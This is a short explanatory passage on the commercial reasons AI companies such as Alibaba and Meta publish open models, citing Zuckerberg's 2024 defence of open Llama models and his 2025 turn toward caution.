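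A company has the strongest commercial reason to publish when it earns its money from something else. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and developers who build on its free Qwen models may rent its computers to run them. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg said Meta could release its Llama models because selling access to AI was not its business. He expected free models to attract developers who would improve them, and he didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system. He also argued that releasing any one model gave away little, since competitors would soon have something similar.

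Drug companies can publish a discovery and still profit from it directly, because patents protect them. But AI companies often gain little from disclosing a technical advance, Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, told 许. Google patented parts of the transformer, but according to another researcher in 许's article, nobody paid Google for them.

Commercial reasons for openness last only as long as the business conditions behind them. In July 2025, a year after defending open models, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". By then Meta was spending far more on AI and offering researchers very large salaries to catch up with its rivals, so it also had a commercial reason to be more careful.
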